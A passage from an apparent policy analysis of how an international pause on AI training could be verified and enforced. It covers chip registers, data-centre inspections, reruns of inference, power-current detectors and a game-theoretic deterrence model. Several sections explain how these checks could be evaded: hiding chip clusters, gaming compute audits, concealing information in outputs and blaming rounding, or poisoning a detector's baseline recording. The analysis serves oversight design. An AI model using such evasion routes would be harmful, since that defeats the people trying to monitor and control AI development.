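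In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) don't expect satellites or power data to help with sites below about 1,000 H100 equivalents, and they treat satellite images as a supplement even for larger ones. They put more weight on whistleblowers, staff interviews and intelligence agencies. Whistleblower programmes need no new technology, but their success depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. A large hidden project would need builders, electricians, engineers and researchers, any of whom might talk.

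Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for the buildings that house them. Developers can increasingly spread one training run across many data centres, so they don't have to put all their chips in one conspicuous place. The chips may also have been missing for years by the time anyone finds the building.

### What six months could finish

Most of this work doesn't require anyone to stop training models. A pause could speed it up by giving governments a reason and a deadline to exchange records and admit inspectors.

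| Step | Likely time to set up | What a six-month pause could add |
|---|---|---|
| Factory and sales records | Weeks or months | An agreement to share them |
| Owners' declarations | About 100 days for clusters above 100 H100 equivalents | A common deadline |
| First physical count | Months, once inspectors can enter | Permission to enter |
| Software location checks | Up to a year under the House version of the Act | Perhaps wider use |
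| Tamper-proof location checks | Years | Very little |
| Satellite and power searches | Already possible | Visits to suspicious sites |

Within six months, the parties could plausibly have declarations from all the large owners, a first count of their chips, and a baseline for later inspections. They could not have replaced the world's chips with new ones that carry tamper-proof checks, because replacement follows the hardware cycle. Pausing AI training doesn't speed up replacement, and could slow it if companies bought fewer new chips.

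The draft treaty's timetable is also slower than it looks. It assumes that before the first day, governments are already monitoring clusters above 1,000 H100 equivalents, have trained inspectors, and have prepared secure buildings to receive chips from smaller sites. A government that started from nothing could spend much of a six-month pause recruiting people and arguing over access. Its first count would probably cover the best-known data centres, where a count is least needed.

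Most pauses on training would let factories keep shipping chips and owners keep moving them while inspectors tried to count them. If the parties also froze deliveries and transfers for a few weeks, or at least reported each one, they could agree on a much more accurate baseline count. Companies would dislike this, but it would cost them far less than switching their chips off.

### How many chips could be missing

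A register of every chip in Epoch's estimate would have about 20.2 million entries. How complete it would need to be depends partly on how much compute it takes to train a frontier model. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that the company had trained most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

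The draft treaty's figures imply that one H100 equivalent performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second. There are 8.64 million seconds in 100 days, so the number of chips needed for a run of that length is

10²⁶ ÷ (10¹⁵ × 8.64 × 10⁶) ≈ 11,600.

That is about 0.06% of the world's chips. A register that was 99.9% complete would leave out 20,200 chips, more than the run needs. Chips rarely run as efficiently as the treaty's figures assume, but at 40% of that speed the run would still need only about 29,000 chips, or 0.14% of the total. The example counts every chip as one H100, and many newer chips are faster, so the real number needed could be lower. Even the low estimate for chips smuggled into China, 100,000 H100s, could finish the run in under two weeks if somebody could bring them together.

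No set of accounts will be that precise. Officials would take the number of chips that factories had made, subtract those that owners had scrapped or declared, and treat the remainder as missing. A 1% error in the production figure would be about 200,000 chips, some 17 times as many as the run needs. A small remainder therefore can't prove that nobody has a hidden cluster.

The number of missing chips overstates the danger. Most of them would probably be scattered among small firms and university departments, or broken. They matter only if somebody can gather thousands of them or link them together, and doing either creates further evidence, such as purchases, shipments, power use and people who know about it. A register also makes the chips harder to gather, because fewer sellers can supply them without being questioned.

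The other reason is that frontier developers need chips for research as well as for training runs. Kaplan called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, while arguing that better algorithms had contributed more to recent progress. The operators of a hidden cluster of 11,600 chips might be able to copy a current model, if they knew how, but they would have more trouble getting ahead of everyone else. So a register can be useful without finding 99.9% of chips, as long as it is good at finding large groups of them.

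### Why a register becomes less useful

The larger problem is that the number of chips that matters keeps falling. Ho and colleagues (December 2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that gains in algorithmic efficiency reach about sixfold a year, meaning that a developer needs only a sixth as much compute to reach the same level of capability a year later. The estimate that Carlsmith cites, a halving every eight months, is slower at about 2.8-fold. The 100-day run from the example would then shrink as follows:

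| Years from now | H100 equivalents needed at sixfold a year | At a halving every eight months |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11,600 | 11,600 |
| 1 | 1,900 | 4,100 |
| 2 | 320 | 1,400 |
| 3 | 54 | 510 |

Today such a cluster is just about large enough to detect by satellite. After one year at the faster rate, satellite detection would be much harder, and after two, officials would have to rely almost entirely on sales records, inspections and informants. The cluster would shrink to eight chips, the size that Scher treats as effectively undetectable, after about four years at the faster rate or about seven at the slower rate.

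If a six-month pause stopped large training runs but left researchers free to improve algorithms, the number of chips in the example would fall from 11,600 to about 4,700 at the faster rate while inspectors were still completing their first count. Kaplan also said in his post that public estimates of the compute used to train Anthropic's models had typically been too high. Officials who relied on such estimates would be looking for clusters larger than the training required even at the start of the pause.

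The obvious response is to lower the cluster size at which owners must register. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that experts regularly revise compute limits, using tests that show when a new model has matched an older one with less compute. But each reduction would require more owners of smaller clusters to register, and the draft treaty already allows two years to register clusters of 16 to 100 chips.

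The treaty also restricts research into better algorithms, which would slow the decline if governments could enforce the restriction. The rates in the table come from a period when thousands of researchers worked openly and learned from one another, and a secret team would probably make slower progress. But ideas already published would remain available to everyone.

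## Inspecting data centres and checking what the chips compute

Once inspectors know where the chips are, how hard it is to check what the chips are computing depends on how much the agreement allows. If nothing may run, inspectors only need to confirm that the chips are idle, but if some training may continue, they have to tell permitted runs from forbidden ones that look almost the same from outside.

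| Check | What the inspector receives | Secrets at risk | Readiness in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site is switched off | Power readings, seals, camera footage | Size and layout of the site | Usable now |
| People inspect a working site | Chip counts, wiring, interviews | Layout, suppliers, security arrangements | Usable once inspectors have access and training |
| Audited accounts of chip-hours | Logs of jobs, with the code and data behind them | Research plans, possibly code | A proposal, but one that needs no new hardware |
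| Inference-only verification | Fingerprints of data, plus test results | Customers' data and model weights, if safeguards fail | Small pilots |
| Verified training | Fingerprints of training records, plus test results | Training data, code and weights, if safeguards fail | Early research |

### Confirming that a site is switched off

Inspectors check a shutdown by comparing the site's electricity use with an agreed low level. They can also seal the main switches and leave cameras so they don't have to stay. They learn roughly how big the site is, but nothing about its code, data or customers.

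Checking that a data centre is off is much easier than checking a working one. At 700 watts each, the 11,600 H100s in the earlier example draw about 8 megawatts before cooling. That would be obvious in a data centre that normally uses 100 megawatts and is supposed to be off, but in a working one, customers' demand could easily change the total by that much in a day.

A power reading above the agreed level shows that something is running, but not that it is training. Operators would need to keep some equipment on for security and storage, so the parties would have to agree beforehand on a normal reading. Cutting power to the chips would also be better than accepting a promise to leave them idle, because idle chips still draw some current and can start work at any moment.

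### Sending people into a working site

Inspectors in a working data centre can count chips, trace cables, interview staff and compare what they find with the operator's declared site plan. An extra rack or an unlisted cable would be a reason to investigate. But a visit mainly confirms what equipment is there, because a rack looks much the same whatever it is computing.

To learn more, inspectors need access to the company's software and people. *How to pace the US frontier*, from the AI Futures Project, a group that writes detailed scenarios about advanced AI, recommends giving auditors the same access as a privileged employee. It also suggests that if the government imposed harsh enough penalties, staff interviews and whistleblower protection might be enough on their own. That is plausible inside the United States, but much less so for a secret government project in a country where an employee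 who spoke to foreign inspectors might be charged with treason.

### Auditing the chip-hours

In November 2026 Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, proposed that AI companies regularly report how they divide their compute between uses, and that outside auditors check the reports. A week later Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, described how this could work:

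1. The company logs every job on its chips, including the chip-hours it took, who started it, and which model, code and data it used.
2. It converts the hours on different chips into a common unit. Staff and AI classifiers then sort the jobs into categories, such as serving customers, research that improves capabilities, other research, and idle time.
3. It publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimate of the error and short descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it has labelled as not improving capabilities.
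4. An outside auditor checks the disclosure.

In one example, a company that isn't pacing spends 66% of its compute on improving capabilities, while a company that is pacing spends 20% on improving capabilities and 51% on serving customers.

Lifland says the auditor has to check both that the visible chips did what the company claims and that the company has no other chips. The second check depends on a good register of chips. A mismatch in either check could come from a hidden project, but also from a wrong label or a faulty log.

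Lifland argues, with medium confidence, that nearly every pacing plan short of switching off the chips needs accounts like these. For example, to enforce a rule that a company must wait some months before using a new model in its own research, an official has to know that none of the company's chips are running the model internally, even though the rule doesn't mention compute. The argument seems right, because a company can use unmonitored chips to break almost any rule about AI development.

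The accounts would be approximate. Dean and Larsen judge the basic method too weak to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies strong incentives to game it. They think more thorough auditing could keep the error at about 6% despite those incentives. If this means 6% of a company's total compute, a company that reported using 20% for capabilities might really be using 26%, nearly a third more than it admitted. An error of that size is tolerable if the aim is to slow down.

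Six percent is too large if the aim is to stop. For a company with a million H100 equivalents, it is 60,000 chips, enough to finish the 10²⁶-operation run from the earlier example in less than three weeks. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a draft design for checks between rival states, similarly says that totals such as the share of compute spent on training would probably not be enough to stop a government from cheating.

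The labels are also open to dispute, because a lot of research improves both safety and capabilities. Dean and Larsen would count anything that helps capabilities at all as capabilities work, but admit that they have no crisp definition. To avoid some of these disputes, the AI Futures Project suggests letting companies spend a share of their compute on safety research but requiring them to publish the code and results. A company that used this compute to improve capabilities would then be paying for research that its competitors could also use. Foreign competitors would benefit too, which would make the idea harder to sell in Washington.

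The public would see only percentages, but the auditor would need to look at code, data and research plans. An American company might accept that from an American auditor it could sue, but it would be far more reluctant to open its logs to an auditor from China.

### Rerunning samples of the work

Inference-only verification is meant to show that chips are running only trained models from an agreed list. The main method is to rerun a random sample of the work and check whether the outputs match.

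A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates how likely each possible token is, and the software uses a random number to pick one. If the operator records the "seed" that fixes those random numbers, somebody with the same model and the same request can make the same picks. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) describes a check that reruns the request with the recorded seed and counts the tokens that differ. The checker can feed the whole answer into the model and test every token in parallel, which is much faster than generating the answer again.

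A rival's inspectors can't simply read customers' conversations, so the draft design for rival states separates collecting evidence from looking at it:

1. Devices on the data centre's cables copy all the traffic and compute hashes, which are short fingerprints of the data. Changing the data changes the hash, and nobody can work backwards from a hash to the data.
2. The inspector receives only the hashes. The operator keeps the data.
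3. Later, the inspector picks some hashes at random, and the operator has to load the matching data into a secure computer on the site.
4. That computer confirms that the data fit the hashes, reruns the work, and reports the result in a form that both sides have agreed on.

Because the operator has already committed to the hashes, it can't prepare honest records only for the work that inspectors choose to check. As with serial numbers, inspectors need to check only a small sample. Suppose they rerun a random one in 10,000 responses, and any faked response produces a clear mismatch. If an operator faked 30,000 responses, inspectors would have about a 95% chance of catching at least one, and the reruns would take around 0.01% of the compute.

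A mismatch does not always mean that the operator cheated, though. Chips round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions affects the total. If a chip keeps three digits and adds 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right, it gets 100, because it rounds away each 0.4. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8 and rounds to 101. Differences like this can change a token, so an operator could use different software, or hide information in its answers, and blame the mismatches on rounding.

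In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) found that rounding was repeatable in tests on several families of models, provided that the checker knew the hardware, the software, how the operator had divided the model between chips, and how many requests each chip had processed together. The only random results came from certain routines for compressed models, which operators can usually avoid. Cankaya also wrote a program that runs on ordinary processors and reproduces every rounding step of four types of Nvidia chip, so an inspector would not need identical chips. If the operator records the right details, the inspector can reject any answer that does not match exactly.

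That removes a serious weakness, but the test on a complete model used one with about 4 billion weights, far fewer than frontier models have. Amodo's pilot, which puts devices on the network cables of a rack of Nvidia H200s, uses the more tolerant method from *DiFR* (2025), which compares tokens with those from a trusted reference run. This method also has commercial uses. When Moonshot AI checked companies that were running its Kimi K2 model, some matched the original only 61–72% of the time on a rough measure of how it used tools. Customers who want the model they paid for will help fund better checks, whether or not there is a pause.

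FlashProve, a system from Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), lets an operator commit to a model and then produce a cryptographic proof that the model produced a given response. An inspector would check the proof instead of repeating the computation. Anthropic lists checks on pacing rules among the possible uses.

The cable devices are less advanced. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, designed one that also removes subtler signals, such as messages encoded in the timing of data. They expect a demonstration model to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. A demonstration would show that the design works, but inspectors would then need devices for every cable that leaves a monitored hall.

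### Looking for work that nobody declared

Rerunning answers shows that the declared work is genuine, but not that the chips did nothing else. An operator could serve customers as declared and use the spare capacity for training, so inspectors also need a way to detect work missing from the records.

The electrical current a chip draws can help show what it is computing. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a probe to the power supply of one H200 at Amodo and recorded 23.4 hours of activity. Earlier detectors learned from labelled examples of training, and some did badly when an operator disguised training in a way those examples didn't cover. Kimpson gave the detector only examples of permitted activity (answering requests and sitting idle) and had it raise an alarm at anything else.

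On the test day, Kimpson hid 192 bursts of training inside ordinary inference. They lasted from about five seconds to four minutes. Four were excluded because the recording cut them short. The detector caught all of the other 188, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

This result is impressive, but the scale was very small. The model had 168 million weights, thousands of times fewer than the largest models, and Kimpson didn't test an operator who studies the detector and adapts. At one false alarm every 8.8 hours per chip, a hall of 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 an hour, though that rate is based on a single alarm and the real number could be much higher or lower. Inspectors would presumably ignore single alarms and look for thousands of chips reacting together, as they should during a large training run, but nobody has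 shown that this works in a full data centre.

The detector also depends on an honest recording of permitted work. If the recording leaves something out, the mistake is obvious because the detector raises false alarms. When the recording had no examples of an idle chip, the alarm was on for 99.97% of idle time. But if the operator slips a little training into the recording, the detector can stop reacting to training without any sign of a problem. Inspectors can test the detector on known training, though Kimpson found that this exposes only some of the failures.

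A shutdown could help here, because inspectors who already control an idle data hall are well placed to watch the first permitted jobs start and make a clean recording. They would probably have to make a new one whenever the operator changed its models or software, so the recording would not stay useful for long after they left.

### Whether to begin with inference

Some people in the field want to perfect inference-only verification before attempting anything harder. In the AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, a scenario in which the US and China delay superintelligence until 2040, governments verify inference first and training later. The case for this order is strong. A rule that permits only listed models is simple, inspectors can rerun a single answer with little computing power, and companies can keep earning money. Most of the cable devices and secure computers used to verify inference would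 also be useful for checking training later.

In *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, Lui (2026) warns against putting most of the field's technical and political effort into that approach. She does not think the work is useless, nor does she call for a rush into verifying training, which she says is probably harder but would let some training continue.

If inspectors can verify only inference, governments must either ban all training on the monitored chips or allow some that nobody can check. This limitation could matter a great deal over a long halt. A total ban would stop many safety experiments and prevent companies from retraining a model after discovering that it helps people make weapons. Countries that were behind when the halt began would have to stay behind, which gives them less reason to sign.

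Inference can also advance AI development. Developers already use it for research, and a permitted model could produce training data for another model. Rerunning the inference would confirm only that the permitted model did the work. As models become better at research, a rule that allows unlimited inference restrains progress less.

These drawbacks are fairly small for a pause of a few months, and starting with inference seems sensible. But they grow with every year a halt continues, so engineers should be working on training verification long before governments need it.

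The AI Futures Project envisions a partial pause of this kind as a first step for the United States. Companies would use their compute only to serve outside customers and leave the rest idle. They would also agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on customers' conversations. The project thinks the government could impose this with almost no preparation, but acknowledges that companies might stockpile data for later and that engineers would keep making inference more efficient. Because the plan relies on auditors, whistleblowers and American law, it would be a useful trial of audited accounts but would not reassure Beijing.

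### Checking permitted training

To verify training, inspectors need evidence that a run used the declared code, data and amount of compute. In the method Ansari describes, the operator regularly saves a snapshot of the model's weights and records which data came next. An inspector picks two neighbouring snapshots, repeats the training between them, and compares the result with the later snapshot. If the two differ by more than rounding error, the records don't describe the training that took place.

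Repeating part of a training run takes much more computation than rerunning an answer. An inspector with 100 chips would need almost five days to repeat one hour of a run on 11,600 chips. Repeating one minute would take about two hours, but the operator would then have to save a snapshot every minute. If each snapshot took up 10 terabytes, which is plausible for a model with a trillion weights, a 100-day run would produce 1.4 million terabytes of snapshots, compared with 24,000 if the operator saved one every hour.

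*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) proposes a way for a customer to check fine-tuning, a smaller round of training that adapts an existing model. The customer splits the training into blocks and reruns chosen ones separately inside a protected area of a chip, so many machines can share the work. A customer checking on a supplier can accept a protected area designed by a commercial chip company, but a government checking on a rival probably can't. Cryptographic proofs would avoid the need for trusted chips, but according to *OVIG* (2026) they still require a lot of computation and are hard to use on large training runs.

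Even a perfect check would show only that the operator followed the declared training recipe. Somebody would still have to decide whether the recipe was safe and test the finished model. Ansari describes the methods for checking training as nascent, and nothing published in 2026 suggests they could be ready for a treaty within months.

### Showing enough without showing too much

Better engineering may not persuade a government to open its data centres. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that monitoring must reveal enough to reassure the other side, but not so much that it endangers the side being inspected. Often no level of access does both, so the two sides make no deal even if both would be better off with fewer weapons. They found evidence for this in Iraq after the Gulf War, the arms races between the world wars, and the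 Cold War.

They argue that a deal is possible only if the inspected side can safely give as much access as the inspecting side needs to be reassured. For AI, the inspected side may be able to give only limited access safely, because foreign inspectors could learn how a company trains its models, how it protects them, which military agencies use them and where to attack the building. But the inspecting side needs a lot of access, because the forbidden activity is a computation that leaves little to see.

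The usual reply is managed access, in which the host limits what inspectors see but must still show that it is complying. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state may cover sensitive equipment, log off computers and let inspectors into only a random selection of rooms, but it must then make every reasonable effort to show its compliance in some other way. The aim is to lower *a* without raising *b*. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, argues that new tools could do the same for AI without exposing the secrets of states and companies. Hashes and secure computers are a technical form of managed access, because the inspector gets an answer without seeing the data.

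This is a good reply, but it relies heavily on the secure computer. The inspecting side needs to know that the computer's reports are accurate, and the host needs to know that it isn't passing on the host's secrets. Researchers in nuclear arms control spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and failed with anything more complex than extremely simple chips. The draft design for rival states therefore has each side bring its own computers and compare their results. Both sides would need to trust only simple optical parts, which they could take apart and examine.

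The idea is promising, but no two rival states have tried it. The draft also does not explain how to install everything securely or how to investigate a failed check. Failures can also leak information, because an inspector who can trigger a fault on purpose learns a little each time. The parties would therefore have to agree on how many faults are normal.

*Plan A* proposes making all AI research public, which would leave inspectors with far fewer secrets to steal. That might work if every leading country agreed, but a government that won't let inspectors see its companies' code is unlikely to publish it.

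### What inspectors would learn from a shutdown

A full shutdown does well on Coe and Vaynman's test. Inspectors can be fairly sure that a site is off without seeing anything very sensitive, so rivals could agree to this check sooner than to any other. In the earlier model, the parties would have a good chance of keeping such a pause and being able to show that they had kept it.

But inspectors would practise only part of what a long halt requires. After a three-month shutdown, they would know how to gain access to sites, count chips, seal switches and read meters. They would not have audited logs, rerun answers or investigated alarms. If governments then wanted a halt of several years with data centres running, inspectors would be attempting these harder checks for the first time. Officials might even have too much confidence in the inspectors because the shutdown had been easy.

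Inspectors would get more of the practice they need, especially in handling failed checks, if a pause let permitted models run than if it stopped all of them. A check might fail because of cheating, a software bug or a stray particle that flips a bit in memory. Engineers can learn in a laboratory how often harmless faults occur, but not how two suspicious governments will behave when one appears. But cheating would be easier to hide in a partial pause, and an unexplained failure could end it.

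The parties could combine the two, starting with a few weeks of complete shutdown in which inspectors count the chips, fit the cable devices and prepare the secure computers. Operators could then restart one hall at a time, running only permitted models, and any hall that failed its checks without a good explanation would be shut down again. Operators would have a reason to cooperate, because halls that passed early could start earning money sooner.

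This would work only if the equipment already existed. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* gives a rough guess that even fairly crude measures, such as wiping the chips' memory every few minutes, might take about a year to put in place. They might then hold back training for at least another year while engineers developed better checks, unless AI-driven research produced a way around them sooner. At the end of 2026, that is a big exception because AI is already doing a growing share of the research at leading companies.

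A shortage of people is probably a bigger obstacle than money. *Plan A*, as summarised by Rodriguez and Cox, estimates that the first hardware would cost less than $10 billion and add perhaps 0.1–1% to the price of each new data centre. In August, Perrigo (2026) described the engineers in this field as a small group in *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race*. More than 100 researchers and engineers attended a May workshop on ways for outsiders to check AI systems, according to *AViD Workshop 2026*, but their interests ranged well beyond treaties. Milton, who runs Amodo and admits that he is promoting his own business, argues in *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification* that the British government should join existing projects before it starts its own.

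If a six-month pause began now, inspectors could probably install the new equipment in a few data halls at most. Testing it there would still help the American and Chinese governments find out whether Chinese inspectors would accept a result from an American data centre, and whether the Americans would let them check it. Amodo and Lucid can't learn this by trying to defeat their own systems on their own racks.

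## Deterring and answering a breach

Detecting a forbidden training run may not deter the next one. Iklé (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, argued that the risk of detection deters a government only if it fears that the consequences will outweigh its gains from cheating. He examined four kinds of consequence: the reaction of world opinion, the political reaction of the injured country, military measures that restore the position the injured country would have had without an agreement, and military measures that go further. Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, still considered this the fundamental question about compliance.

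A country that discovers a breach of an AI pause has to persuade other governments that the breach happened. It then has to stop the work if the breach is at home, penalise the offender if it is abroad, or resume development itself.

### Getting others to accept the finding

Evidence that convinces one government may not convince the rest. American officials might learn of a hidden data centre from an informant they can't expose, and an accused government can blame a failed check on faulty software. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues gives the accused country 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself, half what the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. An accuser that isn't satisfied with the explanation can ask the treaty's Executive Council for a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site. The host must open the site within 24 hours of the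 council's decision. If the council decided quickly, inspectors could arrive about a week after the first complaint.

However, the council has to approve the visit by consensus, and its first members would be the United States and China. Under the current draft, either could block an inspection of its own sites. Blocking one would look suspicious, and both countries would have their own intelligence to rely on. But governments that wanted an agreed finding before imposing sanctions might never get one.

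A short pause would be good practice for answering a breach, because the response needs people and rules more than new technology. Even if nobody cheated, the parties could investigate the harmless faults that any system of checks produces, or stage a false alarm and time each step.

### Stopping work at home

Under the draft treaty, each country would assign a domestic agency to punish forbidden research and change its laws where necessary. In June 2026, the US restricted access to Anthropic's newest models but did not restrict further training. To enforce a halt, officials would need the power to order a training run to stop, enter the building, and cut the electricity or remove the chips.

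A short pause adds more enforcement capacity if legislators require it, because they then have to decide what officials may do. A voluntary pause by companies gives officials no new powers. If a company sues over a required pause, the case will help settle whether those powers are lawful. Even if the law expired with the pause, legislators could pass the same text again. Domestic law helps little, though, when the government itself is running the secret project.

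### Penalties abroad

If the council found a violation, it could demand extra monitoring, require the offender to give up chips, or call for sanctions. It could also recommend what Scher and colleagues call protective actions, which include cyberattacks, seizing chips and military strikes on AI hardware. Outside emergencies, countries would first try measures such as trade restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. Members would promise not to retaliate against a measured protective action, but a nuclear-armed government whose data centres had just been bombed might not keep that promise. The precedents the drafters cite, such as the Stuxnet cyberattack and the 2025 airstrikes on Iran's nuclear programme, were attacks on much weaker states.

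*The Closing Window* (2026) acknowledges that leaders might be unwilling to use force, which would weaken deterrence. But it suggests that leaders worried enough to restrain their own AI development would probably be worried enough to enforce the rules on others.

Cutting off chips is less dangerous, and a few countries control most of the supply. The AI Frontiers article that favours whole-lab inspection treats this as a fallback. If either country refused or withdrew access, the other could restrict exports or sabotage important suppliers. But an embargo works slowly, because the offender keeps the chips it already has, and they last several years. It would do little to stop a secret training run that needed only a few more months.

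The United States also has less to threaten China with, because it already restricts chip sales there. An agreement could make losing access to chips a stronger threat. The draft treaty lets members buy AI chips and denies them to outsiders, so a government that broke the rules could lose a supply it relied on. The risk is that it would already have bought more chips to use in the breach.

Some writers assume these penalties would be weak. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers a case in which no member can switch off another's chips and concludes that countries would comply mainly to protect their reputations. Reputation matters most to a country that expects to keep trading with the others.

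A short pause would give governments almost no practice with penalties. They would hope never to impose any, and sanctions imposed in the second month of a three-month pause would barely have begun to have an effect before the pause ended. The parties could at least agree beforehand which breaches would bring which penalties.

### The threat to resume

A government can also answer a breach by letting its own companies resume the paused work. This needs no consensus or foreign help, and it comes close to Iklé's idea of restoring the position that would have existed without the agreement. But the government has to act within the response window, which is the time a country has to detect a breakout (an advance by one party while the others keep the pause) and respond before the other side overtakes it.

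Restarting takes up part of that time, because companies have to bring staff back to the work, turn on the chips and reload their experiments. A company that has dismissed its researchers will take longer. A short pause would test restarting better than it would test any other response to a breach, because the pause ends with a planned restart. Each government would then know whether its companies needed two weeks or two months to restart.

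A country might also leave openly. Finke recommends requiring four months' notice, because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre to date took about that long. A three-month pause would therefore need either a much shorter notice period or no right to leave early.

### Gan's model of an agreement

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, asks whether two rivals can afford enough monitoring for the threat to resume to deter cheating. In the model, a leader and a follower six months behind it have both paused. At a review date, each government chooses whether to keep the pause or secretly advance. There are four payoffs:

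| What happens | Payoff | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both countries pause | *C* (cooperation) | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| A country advances and its rival doesn't respond | *T* (breakout) | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both countries advance | *R* (race) | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| A country waits while its rival advances | *S* (waiting) | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

Gan gives survival a value of 1 and strategic control a further 4. The two countries share the 4 equally unless one breaks out and takes it all. They have a 90% chance of avoiding catastrophe if both pause, 80% if one advances and 60% if both advance. Developing AI lowers a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing lowers it by 0.2.

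Both countries would rather pause together, for a payoff of 2.5 each, than race, for 1.0 each. Without monitoring, however, they race, because each does better by advancing whatever the other does. A country that advances gets 3.2 instead of 2.5 if its rival pauses, and 1.0 instead of 0.6 if its rival advances.

Now add monitoring. Let *m* be its intensity, meaning the average number of findings a month that it would produce during a breakout, and let *w* now stand for the response window in months. The chance that monitoring produces no finding within the window is e⁻ᵐʷ. A country that escapes detection gets *T*. If its rival finds out in time and restarts, it gets *R*. Keeping the pause is at least as good as cheating when

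*C* ≥ e⁻ᵐʷ*T* + (1 − e⁻ᵐʷ)*R*.

Subtracting *R* from both sides, rearranging and taking logarithms gives the deterrence condition:

*m* ≥ ξ/*w*, where ξ = ln[(*T* − *R*)/(*C* − *R*)].

The quantity ξ (xi) measures how tempting a breakout is compared with cooperation. With the payoffs above, it is ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383. If the window is half as long, the countries need twice as much monitoring.

They also have to be willing to pay for it. Each pays η (eta) for every unit of monitoring, so it will join only if *C* − η*m* is at least *R*. This gives the participation limit:

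*m* ≤ (*C* − *R*)/η.

Gan sets η at 27, so *m* can be at most 1.5/27 = 0.0556 findings a month, or one every 18 months on average. An agreement has to satisfy both conditions, which is possible only if the window is at least 0.383/0.0556 = 6.89 months.

At the start of the pause, the leader has 12 months to answer a breakout by the follower, so 0.0319 findings a month are enough to deter one. This is surprisingly little monitoring, since the average wait for a finding would be about 31 months and a breakout would have only about a 32% chance of being caught in time. It is enough in theory because the follower's payoff is 3.2 if the breakout isn't caught in time and 1.0 if it is, which averages 2.5, the same as the payoff for complying.

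A government that feared losing control of AI would probably want better odds. To catch 90% of breakouts within 12 months, monitors would have to produce 0.192 findings a month, about three and a half times as many as either country would accept. At that participation limit, they would catch only 49% in that time. An agreement could therefore satisfy Gan's conditions and still be a poor defence against a leader who overrated his chances or didn't calculate this way.

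### Why the window shrinks

The number of chips in the world keeps growing during a pause. A country that starts cheating in the second year has more compute than it had in the first, while the frontier it is trying to reach hasn't moved. Gan assumes total compute doubles every six months, and that this doubles research capacity every year.

| Months since the pause began | Response window (months) | Findings needed each month | Value of cooperating, after paying for monitoring | Can the agreement hold? |
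|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.64 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.49 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.30 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.04 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.70 | No |

After two years, the countries could still buy enough monitoring to deter a breakout, but cooperation would then be worth less to them than the 1.0 they get from racing. The window falls below 6.89 months at month 18.9, so the agreement cannot hold after that.

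How long cooperation can last depends heavily on the cost of monitoring. If the cost halves, cooperation can last to month 31.8, when the planned 36-month pause is so close to its end that a new breakout couldn't succeed before the scheduled restart. If the cost doubles, the countries need a window of 13.79 months but have only 12, so the agreement is impossible from the start. If the restart is delayed by one month, cooperation can last only to month 14.8, and if it is delayed by two months, only to month 10.9.

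Gan assumes that the cost of monitoring stays fixed, which may be too optimistic for a long halt. Koopmanschap and Barten look for each enforcement policy's "breaking point", the amount of compute below which it stops working. They expect the search for hidden sites to fail first, as better algorithms make smaller clusters dangerous. Monitoring would probably become more expensive before then, as the window shortened.

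The model's results also depend on how closely matched the two countries are. Gan's follower needs 12 months to close a six-month gap because 81% of its initial progress comes from absorbing the leader's advances, and it loses that source when the leader stops. A follower with as much compute as the leader would need only 4.4 months. The two countries then couldn't cooperate at the original monitoring cost, but they could begin to if that cost halved. If the two countries were also equal in capability, a secret advance would put the cheater ahead at once, and an agreement could work only if a small lead weren't decisive.

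Finke puts China about seven months behind the United States, close to the gap in Gan's example. Whether China would also take a year to catch up is much less certain, because that depends on how much of China's progress comes from its own research.

### What a short pause would gain and lose

A short pause protects against a breakout by ending soon. If the follower needs 12 months to catch up and the leader will restart after six, the follower can't overtake the leader even by cheating undetected from the first day. If the two countries had equal compute, catching up would take only 4.4 months, so a three-month pause would still be safe in this sense, but a six-month pause would not.

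So the parties could begin a sufficiently short pause before their monitoring was good enough to deter a breakout in a long one. In Gan's terms, anything they learned from it would mean cheaper monitoring or a faster restart later. Inspectors who already knew the sites and procedures might produce the same number of findings at lower cost, and companies that had restarted once might restart faster the next time.

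The drawback is that compute accumulates during the pause. If a six-month pause leads straight into a long halt, the halt begins with a window of 10.25 months instead of 12, so it needs about 17% more monitoring to deter a breakout. Unless the cost of each unit of monitoring has fallen by about 15%, the countries will pay more for the same deterrence.

Gan's figures also indicate how much improvement would make up for the six months. The date of month 24.9 in the first row is interpolated from them:

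| Improvement during a six-month pause | Last date on which cooperation can hold, without it | With it | Months gained |
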